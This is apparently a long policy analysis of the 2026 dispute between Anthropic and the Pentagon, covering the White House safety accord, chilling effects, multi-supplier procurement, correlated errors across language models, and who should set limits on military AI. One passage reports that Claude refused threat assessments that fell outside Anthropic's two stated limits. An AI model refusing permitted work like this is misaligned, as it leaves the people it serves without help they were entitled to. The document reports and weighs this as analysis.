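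Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that Anthropic joined OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House in August for a meeting meant to end confusion about the rules for the most advanced models. The people unhappy with the process were at smaller AI labs. Anthropic therefore had better access despite being formally barred than companies that were not barred, probably because its models were too important to leave out.

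The main evidence on the other side is the state dinner Trump hosted on 24 September for China's president, Xi Jinping. The guests included Altman, Musk, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Amodei was absent, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the White House left him off the list, according to ABC Color's *Musk, Altman y los gigantes de la IA, en la cena* (2026), a Paraguayan report. The UN briefing the day before doesn't explain his absence, because Altman attended both. But Amodei had called for stricter controls on American technology that could reach China, which would have made him an awkward guest at a dinner for Xi whatever the Pentagon thought of him. Five days after the dinner, he signed an agreement with the president at the White House.

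### What the White House accord contains

Six executives signed that agreement with Trump on 29 September: Amodei, Pichai, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* sets out the four layers of checks that they accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop a model from hacking into other systems unintentionally.
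2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports.

The accord has no legal force, so no regulator could fine a company under it for skipping an audit it had promised. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The accord also leaves open turning its steps into law "over time".

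Amodei's signature shows that the administration wanted Anthropic in the agreement, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic changed anyone's mind. He had called for a slowdown earlier that month, and none of the four layers requires one. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an earlier version of the same report. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

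The outside audit comes closest to what Anthropic has asked for. But Anthropic's policy recommends third-party oversight, whereas under the accord each company arranges its own auditor. Amodei said afterwards that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The accord also hides disagreement. Huang and Zuckerberg have played down fears of runaway AI, while Amodei has repeatedly warned about it, yet all three signed it. A text that companies with such different views can all accept will tend to leave out what they disagree about. An official who read only the accord would not learn that some signatories wanted to slow down.

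It also leaves out the subject on which Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out. None of the four layers deals with autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's other appearances follow a similar pattern:

| Occasion in 2026 | Main subject | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|
| White House meeting, 17 April | Anthropic's cybersecurity model, Mythos | Amodei took part |
| Pentagon agreements for classified networks, May | Military use | None |
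| White House meeting, August | Rules for the most advanced models | Took part |
| UN Security Council, 23 September | Risks from AI | Amodei spoke |
| White House accord, 29 September | Companies' own safety controls | Amodei signed |

The US government still hears from Anthropic on general AI safety, where OpenAI and others now say similar things, but it has shut the company out of defence work, where Anthropic's position was most unusual. Counting Amodei's appearances would therefore understate how much the exclusion narrowed the discussion of limits on military use of AI.

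### Whether other companies fell silent

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they have seen the government punish someone else for speaking. Lin found that the measures against Anthropic were likely to have this effect. The legal test she applied was whether the government's conduct would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, which doesn't require proof that anyone fell silent. The government did not dispute that its measures met this test. Lin added that a public example works by deterring others, and that the audience here was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors.

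The judge drew partly on friend-of-the-court briefs, in which people outside a lawsuit offer information or arguments. In one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology. Staff at Google and OpenAI had already filed a brief in March. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

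Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". But the harm they said had already happened was commercial: customers had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and some contractors had to rebuild products that relied on Claude. A contractor that drops Claude to protect its Pentagon business has changed suppliers, but it may never have had a public opinion about autonomous weapons to suppress.

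These briefs are weak evidence of silence, because the people predicting it were publicly criticising the government. Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit were also numerous and politically varied. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists, among others, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers, Catholic moral theologians and 149 former judges. As of 22 April, nobody had filed there in support of the Pentagon, although the America First Policy Institute did so in November.

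Most of those supporters had little to lose, however. Retired judges have no government contracts at risk, and the Google and OpenAI employees signed in their personal capacities. Companies that depend on government business are a better test of whether the exclusion frightened anyone.

On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order. It had a commercial reason to do so because it had built Anthropic's products into its own military offerings. It argued that cutting off those products at once could harm the armed forces at a critical moment, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic*. In May Microsoft signed a model-testing agreement with the Commerce Department, so backing Anthropic did not prevent it from taking on that role.

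The other large developers were more guarded. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear in their own names on the April list of Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit. Google's absence is the most interesting, because the same filing shows that it owns at least 10% of Anthropic and so had a financial reason to defend it. Google may have stayed silent because it feared the Pentagon or hoped to win the work that Anthropic was losing.

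Their employees were less cautious. In late February, before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic passed, a group of Google and OpenAI staff published a letter urging executives to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The government had not yet punished Anthropic, but employees of both companies filed their court brief after it did, so the punishment did not silence them all. A separate statement called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and tell workers about their contracts with immigration agencies.

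The first letter asked the executives to "continue to refuse" what the Pentagon wanted, so the staff who signed it evidently believed that Google and OpenAI had been holding out too. But Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Google and OpenAI's later agreements for "lawful operational use" look like a retreat if the staff were right. If Hegseth was right, the exclusion could not have silenced objections from those companies, because they had none.

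Even if the companies did retreat, that would not prove they acted out of fear. Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" covered every AI supplier, so a company that wanted Pentagon business faced the same demand whether or not he punished Anthropic. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, which left little time for the punishment to change its position. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in his leaked memo. But if the contract contains the exclusions that OpenAI describes, the company was still willing to ask for limits and settled them with the Pentagon instead of arguing over them publicly.

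Developers still speak out about AI safety in general. In September, Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, although both of their companies were Pentagon suppliers and Trump opposed a slowdown. Any chilling effect therefore seems mostly limited to public opposition to the Pentagon's terms.

The chilling effect may be stronger among small companies. Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon business and fight two lawsuits. A start-up whose main customer is the Pentagon could not take that risk, and if it dropped an objection before its first meeting, nobody outside would know. This makes the effect hard to measure and suppliers' agreement harder to interpret. When eight companies accept "lawful operational use", the Pentagon cannot tell from their signatures which of them think the term is wise.

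### What officials no longer learn

Before the exclusion, Anthropic gave the Pentagon information that was hard to get elsewhere. In January 2026 Amodei emailed Michael a detailed explanation of the limits he proposed. He said the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes" (unusual situations and ways a model goes wrong). A general needs this knowledge to judge whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, though not to judge whether the weapon would be useful.

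But access to a developer does not guarantee that officials will understand its product. Michael had been corresponding with Amodei for about three months when he wrote his mistaken warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. They were negotiating a contract, which is a poor setting for explaining technology because each side has reason to doubt the other.

The Pentagon replies that other suppliers can fill the gap. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which would "hold any veto power" over the department. These vendors could make up for the loss of Claude as a tool if their models do the same work as well. The loss of information would also matter somewhat less, because a department that has stopped using Claude has less need to know how it fails.

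Other suppliers are less likely to raise Anthropic's reasons for caution. A company that has accepted a military use has little incentive to tell the buyer that its model isn't ready for that use. The Pentagon's own tests offer some protection, but testers have to choose which situations to try, and a developer that has seen its model fail in training can tell them where to look.

Officials outside the Pentagon have lost much less. Anthropic's testing agreement with the Commerce Department is still in place, so government scientists can still examine its models. Anthropic told Lin's court that it briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos outside the company, and that it still talks to agencies often about how to use the model. According to news reports in the court record, NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The dispute over weapons did not stop officials from learning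 what Anthropic had discovered about cybersecurity.

Civilian agencies would have lost far more under the original orders. On 28 February, the day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorise a Claude model and declared its use "strictly prohibited". The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once. Without trying a model, an agency cannot compare it with the one it has or check whether its developer's warnings are true. Lin suspended these bans after a month, which is one reason the lasting loss is mostly in defence.

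Anthropic has probably lost information too. It could never see the military's prompts, or even the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded for them, so it depended on the Pentagon to tell it how the model was performing. It says its government customers gave only positive feedback, apart from the dispute over limits. Without those reports, Anthropic will base its future advice on military AI more on its own laboratory tests and on increasingly outdated experience.

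### A wider argument in public

The dispute also widened the debate by bringing limits on military AI to the attention of people who had never considered them. Anthropic's restrictions had applied to Pentagon work for about two years with little public argument. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against democracies' abuse of AI, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. The designation then led to two lawsuits and formal notices to congressional committees. By 5 March Bloomberg Government was reporting that lawmakers were confused about the designation, in an article that Microsoft cited in its brief.

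The exclusion explains only part of this. Amodei's essay and the first press reports came out while the two sides were still negotiating, so the disagreement was public before Hegseth punished Anthropic. Anthropic's case also does not explain why world leaders at the UN in September were asking whether a human or a machine should make life-and-death decisions. Campaigners and diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for years before the Pentagon bought Claude.

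The lawsuits also shifted the debate from whether Amodei's two red lines are sensible to how the government may treat a supplier. The judges had to decide whether Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic, followed the required steps and interpreted two procurement statutes correctly. They could do so without deciding whether an AI model should choose targets or how often it would choose the wrong one.

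The discussion inside the Pentagon has probably narrowed even as the public one has grown. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons to distrust the company, which gives any supplier that shares its concerns a reason to raise them privately or not at all. Pentagon officials now encounter Anthropic's arguments mainly in the press and in briefs that lawyers wrote to defeat the department in court. A supplier's engineers would be more useful to someone drafting a rule for autonomous weapons, because they could answer questions about a particular failure.

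## Whether defence is better served by several AI suppliers

Pentagon officials might want to buy from several AI developers even if they learned nothing from the developers' disagreements. An army with a choice of models can keep working when one company fails, raises its prices or pulls out. Whether it also gains from suppliers that disagree about military use is a separate question. Since February 2026 the Pentagon has added suppliers while asking them all to accept the same basic standard.

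### Why one supplier is risky

Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier because switching would be slow or costly. It usually builds up without anyone choosing it. An agency picks a model, its programmers write software around it, its staff learn which questions it handles badly, and security officials approve the whole system. Even an equally good rival model is then a worse option, because the agency would have to repeat all that work to switch.

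If a second model is already approved and running, the agency can move urgent work to it quickly. Even when nothing goes wrong, a supplier has less power over price and terms if it knows its customer can leave.

The Pentagon had no such alternative on its classified networks. Of the companies that first joined GenAI.mil, only Anthropic also had models in classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Vincent reports that Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". Any sole supplier could have fallen behind its rivals and left soldiers with an inferior tool.

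Claude's position on those networks was a good reason to add suppliers, but a much weaker reason to remove Claude. The Pentagon can cite that position as proof that one company had too much leverage. If Claude had been one of several models there, though, an officer could have used another model for the two uses Anthropic would not permit.

### What replacing Claude took

The hardest part was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US used to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Analysts use Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and draft one-page reports for senior officers, according to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można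 po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a report by Poland's TVN24 that relays the BBC.

Many of Maven's prompts and workflows were built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to install another model and rebuild parts of its software as a result, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times. The chief executive of one defence contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, while others delayed the switch because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle.

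In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Hegseth's six-month deadline passed at the end of August. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved, and the Maven work had moved "months ago". A Pentagon spokesperson later confirmed to MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

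The BBC's sources said that in late September the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering. This is compatible with Michael's claim if the remaining use was outside Maven, but the sources also described Claude as part of Maven.

The whole process took about seven months, longer than Hegseth had ordered but much shorter than the contractor had estimated. However, the Pentagon was acting on its secretary's orders and had new suppliers eager for the work. An agency with less money or urgency would probably take longer.

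It is also unclear how well the new models replaced Claude. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. But in March, an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael had helped exclude Anthropic, the contractor was anonymous, and neither offered test results. The rival models may also have improved between March and September.

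Adding models does not remove the dependence on Maven itself. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command uses it, and that the deputy defence secretary ordered in March that it become a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. Replacing Palantir would probably now be harder than replacing any model that runs inside its software.

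### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon promised a system that "prevents AI vendor lock".

The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for its most sensitive cloud systems. Level 6 handles secret data. According to DefenseScoop, Level 7 covers top-secret information, but Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, places both levels at secret or below.

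Signing an agreement did not make a company's model available. Some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the Pentagon disclosed no start dates or payment amounts. Stanley said in September that the department could now choose a vendor in days instead of months, but that the whole process, from call for proposals to permission to operate, "could be 18 months". A company still waiting for that permission is of little use as a backup in an emergency.

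The number of companies also overstates the number of independent alternatives. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are important mainly for their data centres. Oracle, for example, runs ten cloud regions for the US government (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Nvidia has backed Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

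Such links matter because one failure can affect several suppliers. Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing both is 0.25%. If both also depend on a data centre with a 2% chance of failing, that chance rises to about 2.2%.

Reflection offers a different kind of protection, because the Pentagon could keep running its own copy of an open model and modify it, though it would need its own engineers to do so.

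Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the move to several models was "long overdue". She said that people who can compare models' answers side by side start to notice that the systems work differently. That could make staff less likely to trust a single answer too much.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

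Both OpenAI and Google say their models should stay out of mass surveillance and some autonomous weapons, but the public evidence about their contracts differs in quality. OpenAI published excerpts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) in February and March, before the Pentagon announced the eight agreements. The reported wording of Google's contract comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, and The Jerusalem Post says Reuters could not verify it.

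| Term | OpenAI | Google, as The Information reported it |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" take place without appropriate human oversight, on one reading |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" take place without appropriate human oversight |
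| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Company's power to object | May end the contract if the government breaches it | No right to veto lawful operational decisions |

OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to existing rules. It applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so it would not stop a use those rules allow. The blogger drew337494 similarly argues in *Perfectly Transparent* that the clause uses the Pentagon directive cited in the contract to require rigorous testing, not to ban autonomous weapons.

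OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part, because it gives a date for the directive but not for "law, regulation, or Department policy".

The surveillance clause, added on 2 March, is stronger. It rules out deliberately tracking Americans even with personal data the government has bought, a practice that existing law does not clearly prohibit in every case. This comes close to addressing Amodei's concern about gaps in the law. But the clause covers only intentional surveillance and begins "[c]onsistent with applicable laws", which lets government lawyers argue for a narrower reading. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

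OpenAI relies more on practical controls than on the contract's wording. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters on them, and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. But a cloud model might still be able to choose a target and send it to a weapon, so OpenAI's filters and staff would have to catch this.

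Google's limits look weaker because its contract uses "should not be used for", which normally expresses an expectation, whereas "shall not" creates a duty. The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that critics therefore call the guardrails largely symbolic. They may still have some value if Pentagon lawyers treat them as guidance, but Google would have little power to make the lawyers do so.

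Google defends providing access to its commercial models "with industry-standard practices and terms" as responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. More than 600 of its employees had urged Pichai to refuse all classified work, fearing that the military could use the technology in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

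### Eight companies under one standard

A buyer can have many suppliers that all take the same position on how it may use their products. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's permission for "any lawful purpose". The companies may disagree privately, and OpenAI obtained more specific limits than Google appears to have. But none of the eight companies has publicly kept a right to refuse a lawful military use, except perhaps OpenAI through its surveillance clause.

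The Pentagon has a practical reason for wanting uniform terms. A senior administration official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that Anthropic's two categories of prohibited use contained a large grey area and negotiating individual uses would be unworkable. If each of eight suppliers had its own exceptions, a commander might need a lawyer to compare the contracts before moving a task from one model to another. On this argument, suppliers are interchangeable only if they all permit the same uses.

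This is a good argument for common terms, but those terms could include limits. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon did so, a commander could switch between models as easily as under a standard with no exceptions. The remaining drawback would be that no supplier would provide the excluded uses.

Suppliers also don't have to be interchangeable for every task. Michael himself said the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission". If the Pentagon can send urgent questions to Grok because it is fast, it can also avoid sending surveillance work to a company that refuses it. The official's objection is stronger for borderline cases, where nobody can tell in advance whether the company would refuse.

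Competition between suppliers can also make their positions more alike. A company that refuses a contract term loses more if several rivals will accept it, and its refusal achieves less because the military gets the capability anyway. Fortune reports that Google could defend its deal by pointing out that other companies had signed too, and that refusing carried legal and business risks. Having more suppliers therefore strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position on usage limits as well as on price.

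### Whether red lines make a supplier unreliable

A refusal written into a supplier's terms is the easiest kind to plan for, although Michael calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of what its terms rule out. The Pentagon can test another model for the job before it needs one, or decide not to buy the first model. The refusal becomes a serious problem if no other supplier can do the work, or if a contractor has hidden the restricted model inside a larger product.

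An unexpected refusal during an operation is much more dangerous, because an analyst may have only minutes to find another tool. A second supplier helps only if its model is already approved and connected. Not all such refusals result from red lines. Claude had refused threat assessments that neither of Anthropic's two limits covered.

A supplier can also change how a model behaves after the military comes to depend on it. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although the government no longer claimed that the company could alter an installed model. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety filters in its Pentagon deployment and can update them while the models are in use.

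On these accounts, OpenAI has more technical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more because OpenAI accepted the lawful-use clause, or the two may have agreed to unpublished limits on updates. But if the danger is that a supplier could change a working model, the buyer should ask who controls the updates, regardless of the supplier's views on autonomous weapons.

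The Pentagon has tolerated at least one refusal from another supplier. According to Tom's Hardware, Google pulled out of a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms in February after an internal ethics review, and still won a classified agreement about two months later. Google had declined to build a new product, which is less disruptive than restricting one that soldiers already use. Still, the episode shows that a company can object to some military work on ethical grounds and remain a useful supplier for the rest.

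### Whether different models make different mistakes

Having several models also seems to help catch errors. If one model misreads a satellite image, an analyst could notice because another gives a different answer. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how far that is true. They took existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice exam questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

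| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Rate from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Comparing two models' answers to the Stanford questions would therefore have revealed a disagreement in only 40% of the cases where both were wrong, rather than the 67% expected if errors were random.

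On the Stanford leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the company mattered slightly more than accuracy (6.6 points compared with 5). A military that buys only the best models may therefore get less variety than it expects, even if it buys them from different companies.

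The researchers also simulated hiring to test the effects of shared judgements. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but with the language models around 20% received none. Analysts who use several models to sort intelligence reports could similarly miss an important report if all the models ranked it near the bottom.

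Exam questions are a limited guide to military work, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would often choose the same one. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models may agree on the right answer, and the study will count their agreement as a shared error. These effects could account for some of the agreement. The models tested are also at least a year older than those the Pentagon now uses.

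*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found an extreme version of the pattern, but only on a few questions. It compared 37 models on more than 12,000 problems and identified 160 that every model failed. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these, and 36 chose the same wrong answer on six more.

According to later work, buyers need to measure shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how different a group of models is, and recommends comparing the models' behaviour directly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that standard training often does not produce models with different errors unless developers aim for them.

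A second supplier would still be useful if the first went out of business, because a backup model can keep work going even if it makes the same mistakes. Models that share exam errors can also behave differently in other ways. In Payne's crisis games, models differed greatly in when they escalated. But a developer's unusual views on surveillance or weapons are no evidence that its model makes unusual errors. The Pentagon would have to give Claude and its current models the same military tasks and compare the answers to find out whether Claude would catch mistakes that the others miss.

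## Who should decide the limits on military use

The Pentagon could object to Anthropic's limits even if Claude worked perfectly and the limits were wise. In a democracy, elected leaders decide how the military fights, and a company that forbids a lawful military use of its model seems to take part of that decision for itself.

### The argument from elected authority

The argument has three premises:

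1. People whom voters can remove should decide how the state uses force and surveillance.
2. Voters cannot remove a company's executives.
3. A supplier that permits some lawful military uses of its product and forbids others makes part of that decision.

If all three are true, the government should reject such terms. In a stronger version of the argument, the government may also exclude any supplier that insists on them.

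American voters can elect a new Congress to oversee the Pentagon, but they have no similar way to change Anthropic's usage policy. On 3 November 2026 they gave Democrats majorities in both houses. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised closer oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts with private companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

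Pentagon officials have mostly framed the argument as one about command. Hegseth refused to give any vendor "veto power", and Freedom Bunker quotes Michael telling CNBC that Anthropic's leaders "don't want to do the things that we need them to do". In a national security memorandum issued on 5 June, Trump asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). *The NDAA* also quotes Hegseth's January strategy memo, in which he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend. That may be a bad judgement, but voters can hold a government responsible for it.

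The political scientist Peter Feaver defended a similar principle for generals in *Armed Servants* (2003), arguing that elected civilians have a right to be wrong about war. A general who thinks a lawful order is unwise should advise against it and then obey, because an army that follows only the orders it likes is no longer under civilian control. A company, however, is not part of the army and can turn down the work.

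The developers accept much of this argument. Amodei said in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI's July principles describe the role of companies as "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The word "alone" still leaves OpenAI some say. The disagreement is mainly about the third premise.

### Refusing a sale

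One reply is that any seller may refuse a sale. If a company makes artillery shells but declines to make cluster bombs, few people would say it has taken control of military decisions, because the army can buy cluster bombs from someone else.

The Pentagon can answer that Anthropic's case is different because the company sold its product but kept conditions on how the military could use it. A company that sells shells to the army has no say in where the army fires them, and officers would struggle to fight a war if they had to check each target against a sales contract.

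But the conditions applied only because officials had agreed to them. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years, much as it accepts a price, and a government that regrets such a deal can renegotiate or leave. The third premise is therefore weak when the government has good alternatives. It was stronger before the Pentagon added other suppliers to its classified networks, because rejecting Anthropic's terms then meant having no frontier model on those networks.

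A government would be right to refuse shells from any maker that could disarm them by radio after delivery, because the maker could then overrule a commander in the middle of a battle. The D.C. Circuit saw some of this danger in Anthropic's theoretical ability to update Claude. A government can remove most of the danger, whichever developer it buys from, by running its own copy of the model and deciding when to install updates.

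### What "lawful" leaves open

Another reply is that "any lawful use" settles little where the law is old or silent. For autonomous weapons, the main US rule is Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon wrote for itself and updated in January 2023. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive distinguishes weapons by what the human operator does:

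| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Also known as |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without further help | Human out of the loop |
| Human-supervised autonomous | Monitors the weapon and can halt an attack | Human on the loop |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or group of targets, that the weapon attacks | Human in the loop |

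The directive bans none of these. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, in keeping with the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the weapon can then operate by itself.

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. Michael holds one of the posts involved in the first approval. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need", but the Pentagon must then tell Congress within 30 days.

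A contract that allows any lawful use could therefore cover a fully autonomous weapon that passed an internal Pentagon review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the rules for that review. Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update it. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change but doesn't need its approval. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

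People who want elected officials to set the limits can answer that legislators may have left a gap in the law deliberately. If so, they have given commanders discretion, and a company that fills the gap overrides that choice. Commanders may also need the discretion. Michael told the senators about a planned space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese missile within about 90 seconds of launch, which would leave little time for a person to approve each shot.

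Anthropic's limit might not cover that interceptor, because the limit concerns lethal weapons and the interceptor's target would be an unmanned missile. The example still shows why people with military knowledge should help write a general rule. But when a technology is newer than the law, as Amodei said of AI surveillance, a gap in the law is weak evidence that legislators chose to leave it there.

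### Knowing where a model fails

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because current models are unreliable, but accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". The Congressional Research Service reported in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in such a weapon. So, as far as is publicly known, the two sides were arguing about a future use. A developer's test results are some of the best evidence about whether a model is ready for that use.

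The decision to use a weapon depends on more than its error rate, though. Suppose a model mistakes one fishing boat in a hundred for an attacker. An admiral might reject it in crowded waters but accept it when armed drone boats are closing in on his ships. The developer can tell him the error rate, but it is his job to weigh it against the danger to his crew, and he is responsible for the result.

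The admiral's responsibility doesn't oblige the developer to sell. An engineer who believes a product is unfit for a purpose can decline to supply it for that purpose, even if the buyer accepts the risk. The risk may also fall on people who had no part in the sale, such as the crews of the fishing boats.

### When the government is the danger

The most serious reply is that a developer's limits can restrain a government that wants to misuse its AI. Watching a whole population used to take thousands of analysts, any of whom could refuse or talk to a journalist. A model that does their work removes that check, and a developer that refuses to allow this use partly restores it.

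Companies are poorly suited to protecting liberty, however. Their executives can drop a limit when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. The government can also buy from a less scrupulous rival. Courts and legislatures have public authority, and their decisions bind agencies whichever model an agency uses.

People's views of such limits may also depend on which company sets them. Suppose a Democratic administration wants to use an AI model for mass surveillance of Americans to find violent militias, and the developer, whose owner campaigns for Republicans, forbids it. Anthropic set the same limit. Someone who admires one company for it and calls the other a saboteur is judging the companies' politics. A consistent rule would let both companies refuse, let the government buy elsewhere, and give neither company a right to the contract.

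The case is harder if a later government removes the legal safeguards. For example, a president could persuade Congress to repeal most limits on domestic surveillance, then use AI to track journalists and opposition candidates. A contract for any lawful use would allow whatever the repeal had made legal, while a fixed limit written into the contract would still apply.

The argument from elected authority is weakest here because it depends on voters being able to remove the government, which this kind of surveillance would make harder. Autonomous weapons aimed at a foreign army don't threaten elections in the same way, so officials have a better claim to make the final decision about those weapons than about surveillance of their own citizens. Even so, one developer's refusal would probably only delay a determined government. It could turn to another supplier or try to compel the first, as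 Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

### A right to refuse and a claim to be consulted

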